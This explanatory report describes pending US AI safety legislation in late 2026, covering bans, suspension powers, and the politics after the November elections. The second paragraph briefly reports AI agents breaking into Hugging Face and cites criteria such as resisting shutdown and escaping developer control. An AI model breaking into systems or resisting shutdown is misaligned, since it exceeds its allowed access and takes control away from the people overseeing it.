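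The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, comes closest to the EU's rules on GM food. It would permanently ban AI that outperforms people across most intellectual tasks, as well as systems able to destroy humanity or take away human control. Developers would need approval before releasing other qualifying advanced models, and some people responsible for violations could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Disagreement among experts would make that approval harder to get.

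The ban's scope also depends on how the bill defines superintelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the criteria include being able to break into secured systems and to keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face by then. The ban might cover existing AI systems if meeting one criterion were enough, but it might cover none of them if a system had to meet every criterion.

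Anthropic's draft bill would have made the June order much harder to impose. The Commerce Department would have had to convince a judge that Fable met the draft's threshold of harm, and that the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Nothing in the public record of the June dispute comes close to meeting that standard. Under the draft, no other federal agency could suspend a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

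A company that had just lost three weeks of sales had an obvious interest in such a rule. But the draft would also require outside evaluators to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. A judge would then have an assessment from someone other than the developer or the minister, which was missing in June.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order suspending a model, or even the developer's internal use of it. This is much closer to what happened to Fable. "Catastrophic" is a high standard, but the secretary would decide whether a model had met it.

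In the Senate, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the negotiators were still arguing in September about how far that power should go and who should run the safety tests. The choice of testers may matter more if experts disagree, because a developer that chose its own could pick optimistic ones.

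### After the November elections

None of these bills had become law by the start of December 2026. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the Senate talks had stalled before the election, and that Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and the American AI Security Act are in committee. Anthropic's proposal was still a private draft in early November.

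The FRONTIER Act's two sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, may stop working together on the bill. They introduced it on July 23, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On November 19, Trahan outlined a new version that would let states keep stricter laws. Obernolte had not endorsed her changes by December 1, and she may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

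Obernolte co-wrote an AI bill that House Republicans hope to pass before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The bill would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 to develop and test safety standards. If it has not passed by January 3, it will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

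Democrats won majorities in both chambers. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Many people object to data centres because of the electricity and water they use, so these voters were not necessarily asking for safety reviews. Still, the new House will include Wiener, whose California bill Newsom vetoed and who now wants federal safety requirements with independent verification.

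Cruz says he hopes the parties can agree next year on how to address catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. But Trump has repeatedly said AI needs little regulation, and he can veto any bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. With at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Democrats would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators, even if every Democrat supported the bill.
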